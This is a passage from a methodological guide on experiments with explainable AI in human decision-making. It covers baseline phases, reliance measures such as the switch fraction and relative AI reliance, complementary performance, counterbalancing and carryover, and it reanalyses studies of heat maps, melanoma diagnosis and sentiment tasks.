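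Regression to the mean grows as the correlation between the two measures falls. *Regressive research*, an article on selecting participants after the fact, gives an example in which the lowest quarter on one measure averaged 1.28 standard deviations below the mean on that measure, but only 0.35 below the mean on the other. Researchers can safely select low scorers if they then assign them randomly to conditions, because all the groups will regress equally. To find out how much these doctors really improved, researchers can select them with one set of baseline x-rays and measure their starting level with another.

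### Keeping the phases and groups comparable

If the same x-rays appear in the baseline phase and the test, doctors may remember them, especially if they learned the answers. New x-rays avoid this but may be harder or easier. If the test set is 5 points harder, a real 5-point improvement won't show up in the scores. The standard solution is to use two sets, A and B, and give half of each group A first and the other half B first, so that differences in difficulty cancel out on average. Two sets aren't needed to compare conditions within the test, as long as everyone sees the same test cases.

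Feedback can differ between phases too. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) has a learning phase, in which participants get feedback on their predictions and may get help with the explanations, followed by a prediction phase with neither. Participants can earn a bonus only in the prediction phase. If their performance changes between phases, the cause could be the feedback, the help or the bonus. Comparing the groups within the prediction phase avoids this problem, because nobody gets feedback and everyone can earn the bonus.

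Feedback may affect how much explanations help. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI. The typical study had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback. Berger and colleagues compared each team with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. With explanations but no feedback, teams did worse by 0.31 standard deviations (95% interval 0.11 to 0.48). With both, they did better by 0.30, although the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). People may need to find out when the AI was wrong before they can learn which explanations to distrust. But none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, and only 24 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations, so the difference could have other causes. Feedback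 in a baseline phase without the tool can't teach people about the AI's mistakes, so they need practice with the tool after the baseline.

That practice can easily favour one group. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), the explanation groups had a tutorial and practised with their interface, while the control group saw one practice example. In the training phase of *CoAX*, the explanation groups predicted each case first without the explanation and then again with it, while the control group predicted each case only once. Explanation groups may do better in such a design simply because they know the task better. But testing a heat map on doctors who have never seen one would also be unfair. In the invented trial, the researchers could give both groups the same number of practice x-rays, the same feedback and the same time, and show heat maps only to the XAI group. In *Exploring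 the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), for example, participants worked through eight practice loan applications before the main session.

### Inflated self-assessment

People who overestimate their own ability may see little reason to take advice. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) tested this in *Knowing About Knowing* with multiple-choice logic questions. They recruited 314 people on Prolific and kept the 249 who passed every attention check. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to technology, answered six questions, estimated how many they had got right, and rated their trust in the AI. They then answered four more questions. For half the participants, these four formed a tutorial that gave the correct answers and the reasons for them. Finally, everyone answered another six questions and repeated the estimate and the rating.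 Half the participants also saw explanations in the form of highlighted phrases.

For each question, participants answered alone, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each batch. He and colleagues used a pilot study to choose batches of similar difficulty, and randomised their order. The scores and self-estimates refer to the answers people gave after seeing the advice, so the first batch isn't a baseline phase.

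In that batch, 101 people overestimated their score. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 32% of the time, compared with 53% for people who estimated their score correctly. They also got 45% of the questions right, compared with 61%. He et al. conclude that overestimating their own performance causes people to reject correct advice, which is called underreliance. The highlighted phrases made no significant difference.

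The causation could also run the other way. The AI was usually right, so people who ignored it for any reason, such as disliking computers, would tend to score lower. If they estimated their scores the same as everyone else did, they would count as overestimators. Bad luck has the same effect, since someone who guesses badly on six questions but expects an average result also counts as an overestimator. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure self-assessment in an unaided baseline phase and reliance on the AI in later questions.

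The tutorial's results raise a similar problem. Among people who had misjudged their score, the tutorial reduced the average error of their estimates from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But people who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% correct to 55%, while overestimators rose from 46% to 51%, a change that wasn't significant. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made the underestimators overconfident or put them off the AI. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, because some of the underestimators had been lucky in the first batch. Over both batches, the scores had a standard deviation of 16 points, and chance alone would produce about 14 on twelve equally hard questions, so luck played a large part. Comparing these underestimators with underestimators who answered the same four questions without feedback would show whether the tutorial did harm.

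This dispute is older than research on AI advice. The classic studies of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that the least skilled people overestimate themselves most, used the same scores to rank people and to calculate the errors in their self-estimates. McIntosh and colleagues used separate baseline puzzles to measure skill, and asked 151 people how confident they were in each test answer. Poor performers were less confident than good ones, as they should have been, and McIntosh and colleagues conclude that the classic pattern is a statistical artefact. But *Blocked Presentation Leads Participants to Overutilize Domain Familiarity as a Cue*, a study of how people judge their own learning, maintains that other research has repeatedly refuted the idea that such artefacts fully explain the effect.

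AI may change the usual pattern, in which low scorers overestimate themselves the most. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with a language model. They overestimated their scores by about 4 points, but low scorers no longer did so more than others. Self-assessment with AI is therefore a poor substitute for self-assessment at baseline.

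### Confidence at baseline

A baseline phase can record people's confidence in each answer as well as whether it is right. In the first block of Li and colleagues' income experiment, participants worked alone and used a slider to give their answer and their confidence in it, from 51% to 100%. In the second block, they did the same and then saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, which averaged 80%. In the third, they worked alone again.

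People's average confidence moved 0.42 standard deviations closer to the AI's in the second block, and in the third it was still 0.30 closer than at baseline. Their accuracy didn't change. The shift in confidence was smaller among people who learned the right answer after each judgement. Every participant worked with the AI in the second block, so some of the shift might have happened without it, but the result is a good reason to measure confidence before people see any advice.

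Baseline confidence might also help predict who will misuse the tool. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) considers the risks that confident people may reject right advice and that unconfident people may accept wrong advice. It isn't yet clear whether explanations change either tendency. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found no evidence, in 206 disagreements between people and an AI, that the link between initial confidence and following the AI differed between two kinds of support. But those disagreements came from only 27 people, and the confidence interval was wide enough to allow a substantial difference in either direction.

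## The test with the tool: team accuracy and reliance

Researchers can compare a team's accuracy in the test with the tool with two standards. The lower standard is the accuracy of people working alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls exceeding this standard human augmentation. The higher standard is complementary performance, which means the team is more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone.

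In the invented trial, the unaided doctors get 70%, the doctors who see the AI's output get 78%, the doctors with heat maps get 80%, and the AI alone gets 80%. Both teams beat the unaided doctors, but neither achieves complementary performance because neither beats the AI alone. The hospital would lose no accuracy by letting the AI read the x-rays by itself. It may still need a doctor to make the diagnosis for legal or safety reasons, in which case augmentation is a reasonable goal.

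Suppose the unaided doctors are right on 75% of the x-rays that the AI gets right and on 50% of those it gets wrong (0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 50 = 70). On 10% of all the x-rays, the unaided doctor would then be right and the AI wrong. A team that always sided with whichever of the two was right would score 90% (80 + 10), so the doctors with heat maps could have scored 10 points higher. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that the maximum can be higher still when there are more than two possible answers, because a team may reach an answer that neither the person nor the AI first proposed.

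### Agreement is not reliance

Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. The simplest measure of reliance is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the AI's output, but it can badly overstate reliance. Suppose the AI is right on 80% of the x-rays, and the doctors who use it are right on 90% of the x-rays it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong. There are only two possible answers, so doctors who are wrong when the AI is wrong agree with it, and total agreement is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86%. Unaided doctors, who are right on 75% and 50% of the same two groups of x-rays, agree with the AI on 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 50 = 70%, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway.

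Comparison with the unaided group corrects for this on average but doesn't show whether the advice changed a particular decision. To find out, researchers ask for a first answer, then show the advice and let the person revise. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of reliance and found that 20 used this kind of design. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the design to older research on human advice and describes two common measures. The switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to the AI's. The weight of advice is used for answers on a continuous scale and is the fraction of the distance people move towards the AI's answer. A doctor who first puts the probability of pneumonia at 40%, sees the AI's 80% and settles on 60% has moved half the distance, so her weight of advice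 is 0.5.

Neither measure depends on whether the advice was any good. Relative AI reliance does: among the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right, it is the share in which the person switched to the right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which people kept a right first answer against wrong advice. Both use only disagreements. If a doctor and the AI independently make the same mistake and she sticks to it, the older definition counts that as overreliance, though the advice changed nothing. (It may have stopped her from thinking again, which neither measure would detect.)

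Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give the counts needed for these measures from seven clinical studies. In one, radiologists classified knee scans with advice from a simulated AI. In another, endoscopists assessed videos of growths in the bowel with a real AI tool. These were the disagreements:

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Knee scans | Bowel videos |
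|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 46 | 827 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (underreliance) | 238 | 251 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 202 | 954 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (overreliance) | 21 | 540 |

The radiologists accepted correct advice in 46 of 284 cases, a relative AI reliance of 16%, and kept a correct answer in 202 of 223, a relative self-reliance of 91%. The endoscopists had a relative AI reliance of 77% and a relative self-reliance of 64%. A switch fraction would have shown that the endoscopists followed the AI more, but not that they were mostly right to do so.

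Asking people for a first answer changes the task. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists it among the ways to make people think analytically and so reduce overreliance. An experiment that uses this design to measure overreliance therefore also reduces it. If the hospital's software will display the AI's output next to the x-ray from the start, doctors will probably follow wrong advice more often at work than they did in the experiment. Researchers could instead display the output from the start and use the unaided group to estimate how often doctors would have agreed with it anyway. If they also need case-by-case data, they can ask a random half of each group for a first answer and measure how much this changes the results.

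### How the mix of cases decides the result

A tool that makes people follow advice more readily will help when the advice is right and hurt when it is wrong. To see how this adds up, let a be the AI's accuracy on the test cases. Each group's accuracy is a weighted average:

accuracy = a × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − a) × (accuracy when it is wrong)

Subtracting the AI condition from the XAI condition gives

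explanation effect = a × (change when the AI is right) + (1 − a) × (change when it is wrong)

In the invented trial, the AI is right in 80% of cases (a = 0.8). The heat map raises doctors' accuracy from 90% to 95% when the AI is right and lowers it from 30% to 20% when the AI is wrong. The explanation effect is therefore 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 percentage points.

With the same doctors, AI and heat map but a different mix of x-rays, the heat map's effect would be zero when 5a = 10(1 − a), or a = 2/3. If a were lower, the heat map would do harm.

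| AI alone | Unaided condition | AI condition | XAI condition | Explanation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90.0% | 72.5% | 84.0% | 87.5% | +3.5 points |
| 80.0% | 70.0% | 78.0% | 80.0% | +2 points |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 |
| 60.0% | 65.0% | 66.0% | 65.0% | −1 point |

So the choice of test cases can determine whether an explanation appears to help or hurt. It also affects complementary performance, but not in the same direction. When the AI gets 90% of cases right, the heat map looks most useful, but both teams do worse than the AI alone. When the AI and the unaided doctors each get 66.7% right, both teams score 3.3 points higher than either alone, and the heat map makes no difference.

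The table assumes that the mix of right and wrong advice doesn't change how often doctors follow each kind. But doctors who discover that the AI is wrong on four x-rays in ten will presumably follow it less, with or without a heat map. The results also depend on which of the AI's mistakes the researchers include, since some are obvious and others would fool almost anyone.

Researchers should therefore report the two changes separately, so that a hospital where the AI is more or less accurate can work out its own total. The change when the AI is wrong is harder to estimate. In a trial with 50 x-rays, the AI gets only ten wrong. If the heat map's effect varies between such x-rays with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over ten has a standard error of about 6 points, however many doctors take part. Adding more x-rays that the AI gets wrong makes this estimate more precise, but participants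 then see a less accurate AI than the one they would really use.

### An experiment with matched accuracy

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that teams in earlier experiments had little chance of complementary performance, meaning higher accuracy than either the person or the AI alone. In several of those experiments, explanations raised people's accuracy, but the AI alone was more accurate than the team. In one test with fake hotel reviews, people alone got 51% right, the team 75% and the AI 87%.

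Bansal and colleagues therefore matched the AI's accuracy to that of people working alone. In two of their tasks, participants judged whether a review of a beer or a book was positive or negative. In the third, they answered multiple-choice logic questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. In pilot studies, unaided people got 87% right on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on LSAT questions. The researchers then chose 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews, with the AI getting 84% of each set right, and 20 LSAT questions, of which it got 65% right. They also removed ambiguous reviews so that every case had a clear answer.

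About 100 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk took part in each condition. One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence score, which the researchers had calibrated for the reviews. The other groups also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT questions. Some explanations supported only the AI's answer, and others also supported its second choice. An "adaptive" version included the second choice only when the AI's confidence was low. Because poor explanations could have caused a null result, some participants saw explanations that one of the researchers had prepared by hand.

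Participants learned whether they were right after every answer. On the reviews, they earned 5 cents per correct answer, plus a bonus of 50 cents for exceeding 90% accuracy or a dollar for exceeding 95%. The AI scored 84%, so copying all its answers couldn't earn a bonus. The LSAT bonuses were a weaker safeguard against copying, because their thresholds were 30%, 50% and 85%, and copying the AI was enough to reach the second.

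On the beer reviews, these were the results:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaided | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| AI with confidence score | 89% |
| AI with confidence score and explanation of its answer | 88% |

Every team on every task achieved complementary performance, but no explanation beat the confidence score by a statistically significant margin. For the beer reviews (p = 0.24), the 95% interval for the explanation effect, calculated from the published standard deviations, is roughly −2.5 to +0.5 points, so any gain was probably no more than half a point. The hand-made explanations did no better than the automatic ones.

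The null result averages over two opposite changes. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, as in the invented trial. The adaptive explanations made people agree less with low-confidence advice but didn't significantly raise their accuracy. Doubting the AI could only help if they then found the right answer themselves.

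On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on this task were easy for people to spot, so participants learned to rely on it less. That is hard to reconcile with their observation that the AI's errors overlapped more with people's errors on books than on the other tasks. The AI got only eight of the 50 book reviews wrong, so one or two unusual reviews could account for the improvement.

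Participants saw the AI's recommendation before answering, so when their answer matched it, we can't tell whether they relied on the AI or would have chosen the same answer alone. Bansal and colleagues worry that this order led people to anchor on the AI's answer. They add that withholding the recommendation until people have answered would encourage independent thinking but could lose any gain in speed. Among participants who said they used the highlighting on reviews, about three in ten said it helped them read faster, which the accuracy scores don't measure.

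### Heat maps for factory workers and radiologists

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) found clear gains in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. In their first experiment, workers at a Siemens factory looked for defects in pictures of 200 circuit boards. In the second, American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest x-rays. Both groups had 35 minutes. Everyone saw an AI score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect or lesion. A random half also saw a heat map of the suspicious areas.

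Only 14% of the images contained a defect or lesion, so someone who called every image normal would be right 86% of the time. To keep this strategy from scoring well, Senoner and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of abnormal images classified correctly and the percentage of normal images classified correctly.

| | Factory workers | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
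| Participants | 48 | 113 |
| Balanced accuracy, AI alone | 95.6% | 82.2% |
| Balanced accuracy, score only | 88.6% | 79.1% |
| Balanced accuracy, score and heat map | 96.3% | 83.8% |
| Right predictions followed, without and with heat map | 93.5%, 98.6% | 72.4%, 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled, without and with heat map | 86.4%, 96.9% | 57.7%, 50.8% |

The explanation effects of 7.7 and 4.7 points were both significant (p = 0.001 and p = 0.01), and the heat maps didn't slow people down. Senoner and colleagues had expected heat maps to help people follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones, and the factory workers did more of both. The radiologists followed correct predictions more often but overruled fewer of the wrong ones, the same pattern Bansal and colleagues found with beer reviews.

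Neither experiment can establish complementary performance, because nobody worked without AI. Even the comparison with the AI alone depends on the metric. The published rates imply that the AI was right on 45 of the 50 chest x-rays, a plain accuracy of 90%. The radiologists' plain accuracy was about 71% with the score and 79% with the heat map, because they raised many false alarms. They beat the AI on balanced accuracy because they found 90% of the lesions, compared with the AI's 71%, and this metric gives the seven x-rays with lesions as much total weight as the 43 without. Whether that makes the team better than the AI depends on how much worse it is to miss a lesion than to send a healthy patient for another scan.

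### Why did heat maps help when highlighted words did not?

The AI was right more often in Senoner and colleagues' experiments than in Bansal and colleagues', but this can't fully explain the difference in results. The factory workers improved on both right and wrong predictions, so any mix would have produced a gain. For the radiologists, the decomposition gives a gain of 0.9 × 9.7 − 0.1 × 6.9 = 8 points of plain accuracy, and the heat map would lower accuracy overall only if the AI were right on fewer than about 42% of the x-rays. If the AI were right on 84% of them, as it was on the beer reviews, the gain would still be 7 points. However, the AI made only five mistakes in each of Senoner and colleagues' experiments, so the figures for wrong predictions depend on very few images.

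People don't seem to need expertise to benefit from heat maps either. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people from Mechanical Turk, heat maps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points.

The condition without heat maps is a more promising explanation. Bansal and colleagues' participants saw a confidence score and got feedback that helped them learn how reliable it was. Senoner and colleagues' participants saw a score on which 85 out of 100 looks reassuring but is a warning, and they didn't know how accurate the AI was. The radiologists who had only this score rejected more than a quarter of the AI's correct predictions, which left plenty of room for the heat map to help. A clearer score might have produced some of the same gain. Adding a group that saw a calibrated probability instead of a heat map would show how much.

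The tasks also differ, and this may matter most. A heat map shows an inspector where to look. If it marks a missing component, the inspector can compare that spot with the picture of a faultless board next to it and know within seconds whether the AI is right. Highlighted words don't settle whether a review is positive overall, because the reader has to weigh them against the rest of the text. This would mean that explanations help when they make the AI's advice easy to check. Comparing these two research programmes can't prove it, because they also differed in pay, feedback and participants.

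The true effects may be smaller than the published ones. Assuming equal groups, the published effects correspond to standardised mean differences of about 1.0 for the factory workers and 0.5 for the radiologists, far above the 0.09 in Haag's meta-analysis. The factory sample was everyone available on one shift, and with about 24 people per group, only a large observed difference could have been significant. However, Senoner and colleagues registered their hypotheses and exclusion rules in advance, and the results held when they put excluded participants back in, so the gains are unlikely to be an artefact of the analysis.

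### When the AI is better than the people

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two as a team. On average, teams beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) but did worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). Teams beat both by 0.46 when people alone were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when it was the better of the two.

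Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks on which the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People alone identified 81% of bird pictures correctly, and people working with the AI identified 90%. When the task was to detect fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, which was less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

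Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments with and without AI explanations, and they suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations. But these experiments differed in many other ways, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than a randomised comparison of XAI and AI conditions. The same caution applies to Berger and colleagues' more positive re-analysis of these studies, in which teams with both explanations and feedback tended to beat both baselines. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, participants with explanations and feedback beat both baselines, but so did participants with feedback and only a confidence score.

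The seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed follow the same pattern. In three, the clinicians were at least slightly better than the AI, and the team achieved complementary performance. In the other four, the AI was better, and the team did worse than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI makes people too reliant on it to correct its mistakes.

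Their own counts point to too little reliance on the AI rather than too much. In those four studies, clinicians stuck to their first answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements. They kept a right answer against wrong advice at least 84% of the time, but when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 16% to 41% of the time. A tendency to keep one's own answer may also be a simpler explanation for Vaccaro and colleagues' result, since it would help people who are better than the AI and hurt those who aren't. All four studies used simulated AI systems, though, and clinicians might defer more to a real one with a known record.

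A bit of algebra shows what a team needs to do to beat the AI. If people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, then

team accuracy − AI accuracy = share of cases rightly overruled − share wrongly overruled

The radiologists reading knee scans with the AI got 77% of 1,548 decisions right, while the AI alone got 80%. They overruled the AI correctly 202 times and incorrectly 238 times. They also changed 12 answers on which they and the AI had agreed, mostly for the worse. Judging every disagreement correctly would alone have raised the team's accuracy to 94%.

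This makes overreliance a tricky measure when the AI is stronger. Suppose a doctor in the invented trial can't tell right advice from wrong. Her best policy is to follow the AI every time. She will then have the highest possible rate of overreliance, because she follows all of the wrong advice, but she will get 80% right, 2 points more than her colleagues in the AI condition. Although her patients are better off than theirs, her reliance isn't appropriate by Raees and Papangelis's definition, which requires telling good advice from bad.

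It is more informative to measure people's accuracy in their disagreements with the AI, as five of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did, and to compare it with the AI's accuracy on the same cases. The radiologists reading knee scans ended up right in 49% of their disagreements with the AI, and would have been right in 56% if they had always accepted its answer. An explanation that made them always defer would therefore improve their diagnoses, but the hospital would have a reason to keep them involved on grounds of accuracy only if an explanation raised their score above 56%.

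## Separate groups or the same people in every condition

The invented trial has a between-subjects design, in which each doctor works in only one condition. In a within-subjects design, the same doctors work in every condition, and researchers compare each doctor's scores across conditions, so differences in skill between groups can't distort the comparison. But each doctor starts her second condition with experience from the first.

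The main attraction of a within-subjects design is that it needs fewer people. If ρ is the correlation between a person's scores in two conditions, the comparison needs 15.7 × (1 − ρ) / SMD² people in total, while separate groups need 15.7 / SMD² people each. With a correlation of 0.6, detecting Haag's SMD of 0.09 takes about 780 people instead of 3,880, though each has to do the test twice.

When the participants are specialists, this saving can determine whether an experiment is feasible. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists and judged that, at market rates of pay, it would have been impractical to use separate groups to detect anything but a very large effect. *Who Goes First?* (2022) split 19 radiologists into two groups, balanced by experience, and each group worked with an AI in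 a different way. Groups of nine or ten have 80% power only if the SMD is at least about 1.3, which is 14 times Haag's estimate of the explanation effect.

The two designs also measure slightly different things. Separate groups show how doctors perform when they have used only one version of a tool. A within-subjects design shows how the same doctors respond when the version changes, as when a hospital adds heat maps to software its staff already use. But a doctor who saw outputs without heat maps last month and with them today can guess what the researchers are studying, and that guess may affect her ratings of the tool.

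### Practice, fatigue, memory and carryover

Practice and fatigue depend on how much work people have already done. By the third session, doctors know the software better, but they may also be bored. Carryover depends on which condition people did first. Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, define it as the residual effect of the first period on responses in the second. For example, a doctor who learned from heat maps to check the area behind the heart may keep checking it in a later condition without heat maps.

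Researchers often reuse cases to keep the difficulty constant, so it matters whether participants remember them. In *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*, Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026) tested 33 radiologists at least a day after they had read ten chest x-rays. The radiologists said they remembered 50% of the patients they had seen before, but also 20% of patients they had never seen. The test used follow-up x-rays of the earlier patients, and identical images would presumably be easier to recognise.

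The usual remedy is a washout, a gap between sessions that gives people time to forget. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, reviewed 68 radiology experiments in which memory could have biased the results. The median gap was 14 days, but they cite research in which 50 days were enough to remove all conscious memory of the images. Washouts still vary widely, from one week in *The Hidden Variable in Radiological Accuracy* to 28 days in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) and more than six months in *Bringing light to the reading room*. Participants can also drop out between sessions, as 17 of 68 did in the experiment with the 28-day gap.

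### Three phases with the same lesions

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested skin specialists in all three conditions in a fixed order. Each participant classified 15 images of skin lesions, one of them a hidden repeat, as melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or nevus (an ordinary mole). In phase 1 they worked alone, and also chose the features that justified their diagnosis and outlined them on the image. In phase 2 they saw the AI's diagnosis. In phase 3 they saw the same diagnosis with an explanation that named the features the AI had detected and outlined them.

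At least two weeks passed between phases. Participants saw the same lesions in the same order in each phase, but the researchers did not tell them this. In phases 2 and 3, the researchers told participants the AI's sensitivity (the share of melanomas it detects) and specificity (the share of moles it correctly identifies as harmless).

| | Phase 1: no AI | Phase 2: AI | Phase 3: XAI |
|---|---|---|---|
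| Participants who finished | 113 | 117 | 116 |
| Dropouts during the phase | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |

The number of participants rose in phase 2 because seven people from a pilot study joined. The paper reports 120 recruits for phase 1, but its three dropouts and 113 finishers add up to only 116. Few participants dropped out, perhaps because the researchers offered to credit participants as collaborators on the paper.

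The gain from phase 1 to phase 2 was significant (p < 0.0001, for the 109 people who did both), but the gain from phase 2 to phase 3 was not (p = 0.34). The AI alone scored 81%. Participants agreed with the AI slightly more often in phase 3 (79.5% against 77.1%, p = 0.009). When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, but this rise could be due to chance.

Chanda and colleagues also report that explanations raised participants' confidence in their diagnoses by 12.3% and their trust in the AI's decisions by 17.5% (both p < 0.0001). These percentages seem to overstate the changes. The average confidence ratings in the paper imply a rise from about 7.5 to 7.8 on a ten-point scale, or less than 4%. The researchers probably averaged the percentage change for each image, which exaggerates increases. For example, if one rating doubles from 4 to 8 and another halves from 8 to 4, the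 average confidence is unchanged, but the average percentage change is +25%. The trust figure presumably has the same problem, and whether such ratings measure trust well is a separate question.

### From a difference between phases to an explanation effect

Phase 3 minus phase 2 is 73.2 − 72.3 = 0.9 points. This is the explanation effect only if five premises hold:

1. The same people took part in both phases. They did, since the comparison covers the 116 people who finished both.
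2. The lesions were equally difficult. They were, because they were the same lesions.
3. The explanation was the only thing the researchers added. It wasn't quite. Phase 3 also came with a tutorial video on reading the explanations, and it showed whether the AI had strong or weak evidence for each feature, which is a kind of confidence score.
4. Without the explanation, participants would have done equally well in both phases. Practice, fatigue or anything they learned at work in between could make this false.
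5. Having already diagnosed these lesions with the AI's advice did not affect participants' answers in phase 3.

Because everyone went through the phases in the same order, the data can't be used to test the premises about practice and earlier exposure to the lesions. The seven pilot participants had not seen these lesions before phase 2, but seven is too small a sample to measure the effect of repetition.

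This uncertainty affects the null result for accuracy as well as the positive results. Practice could account for the whole 0.9 points, or fatigue could have hidden a larger benefit. The rise in confidence is even harder to interpret, because people may feel surer of a diagnosis the third time they make it, with or without an explanation. The 6-point gain from phase 1 to phase 2 may also partly reflect a change in the task, since participants had to select and outline features only in phase 1.

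### What one point of practice can do

Suppose the heat map in the invented trial is useless, so that without practice doctors would score 70% alone, 78% with the AI's output and 78% with the heat map. If all the doctors go through the conditions in that order and practice adds one point after each phase, they score 70%, 79% and 80%. The heat map then appears to add one point, about as much as the explanations did in phase 3 of the melanoma experiment, and the measured assistance effect is 9 points instead of 8.

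Counterbalancing removes this error by varying the order. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the doctors do only the two conditions with AI:

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Half the doctors | AI: 78% | XAI: 79% |
| The other half | XAI: 78% | AI: 79% |

Each condition now averages 78.5%, so the estimated explanation effect is zero, as it should be. Practice still raises scores, but equally in both conditions.

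Three conditions have six possible orders. *Ptolemy* (2026), a comparison of three interfaces for exploring data, assigned two of its 12 participants to each order, so that every interface came first, second and third equally often. It also rotated the datasets so that no interface was always paired with the same dataset.

### When people can't forget the explanation

Now suppose the heat map does improve accuracy by 2 points, by teaching doctors where to look. Doctors who have seen it would then keep the whole benefit after it is removed, and practice would still add a point.

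| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Half the doctors | AI: 78% | XAI: 81% |
| The other half | XAI: 80% | AI: 81% |

The AI condition averages 79.5% and the XAI condition 80.5%, so the estimated effect is 1 point, half the true one. Counterbalancing has cancelled the practice but not the carryover, because half the scores in the AI condition come from doctors who still benefit from the heat map. In general,

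estimated effect = true effect + ½ × (carryover from AI into XAI − carryover from XAI into AI)

which here is 2 + ½ × (0 − 2) = 1. The error can also go the other way. If doctors came to depend on the heat map and did 2 points worse without it than if they had never seen it, the estimate would be 3 points. Carryover cancels only when it is equal in both directions, which Ho and Min point out researchers usually can't verify in advance. There is little reason to expect it here, since one condition contains information that the other lacks, so Haag was probably right to exclude within-subjects experiments.

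A washout doesn't solve this problem. Two weeks may be enough to forget a particular x-ray, but a doctor who has learned from an explanation to look behind the heart may keep doing so for years. A counterbalanced comparison is therefore more distorted when people learn more from the explanations.

Statistical tests for carryover have low power. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* reports no detectable carryover (p = 0.554) among 51 people who worked with and without AI in random order. Such a test compares people who had one order with people who had the other, so it loses the precision of a within-subjects design. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points and each person's two scores had a correlation of 0.6, a test with the same group sizes would have a standard error of about 5 points and would detect a carryover of 2 points only about 7% of the time.

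Researchers who suspect carryover can analyze only the first phase, which is an ordinary between-subjects experiment. In the table above, this gives the right answer, 80 − 78 = 2 points, but it discards half the data.

A better design would have all the doctors use the AI's output first, then randomly give half of them heat maps while the other half continue without. Both halves would start the second phase with the same practice, having seen the same cases and no heat maps. The difference between the halves in that phase is the explanation effect, and researchers can use the first-phase scores to adjust for baseline differences. A simple counterbalanced design can't provide this comparison, because nobody has the same condition twice. The melanoma researchers could have made the comparison by showing half their participants the AI's diagnosis without an explanation again in phase 3.

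### The eye-tracking experiment

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) recorded where dermatologists looked while they diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas. The study had no unaided condition. The 76 dermatologists in the analysis had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw explanations, a gain of 2.8 points (p = 0.013). Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

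| | Dermatologists | AI | XAI | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam eye tracking | 51 | 77.8% | 81.0% | 0.018 |
| Dedicated eye tracker | 25 | 84.0% | 86.3% | 0.31 |

The researchers did no sample-size calculation. They think the benefit was clearer than in the 2024 experiment because the AI was more accurate, the task was simpler, with no ratings, and the explanations showed only what the AI was most confident about.

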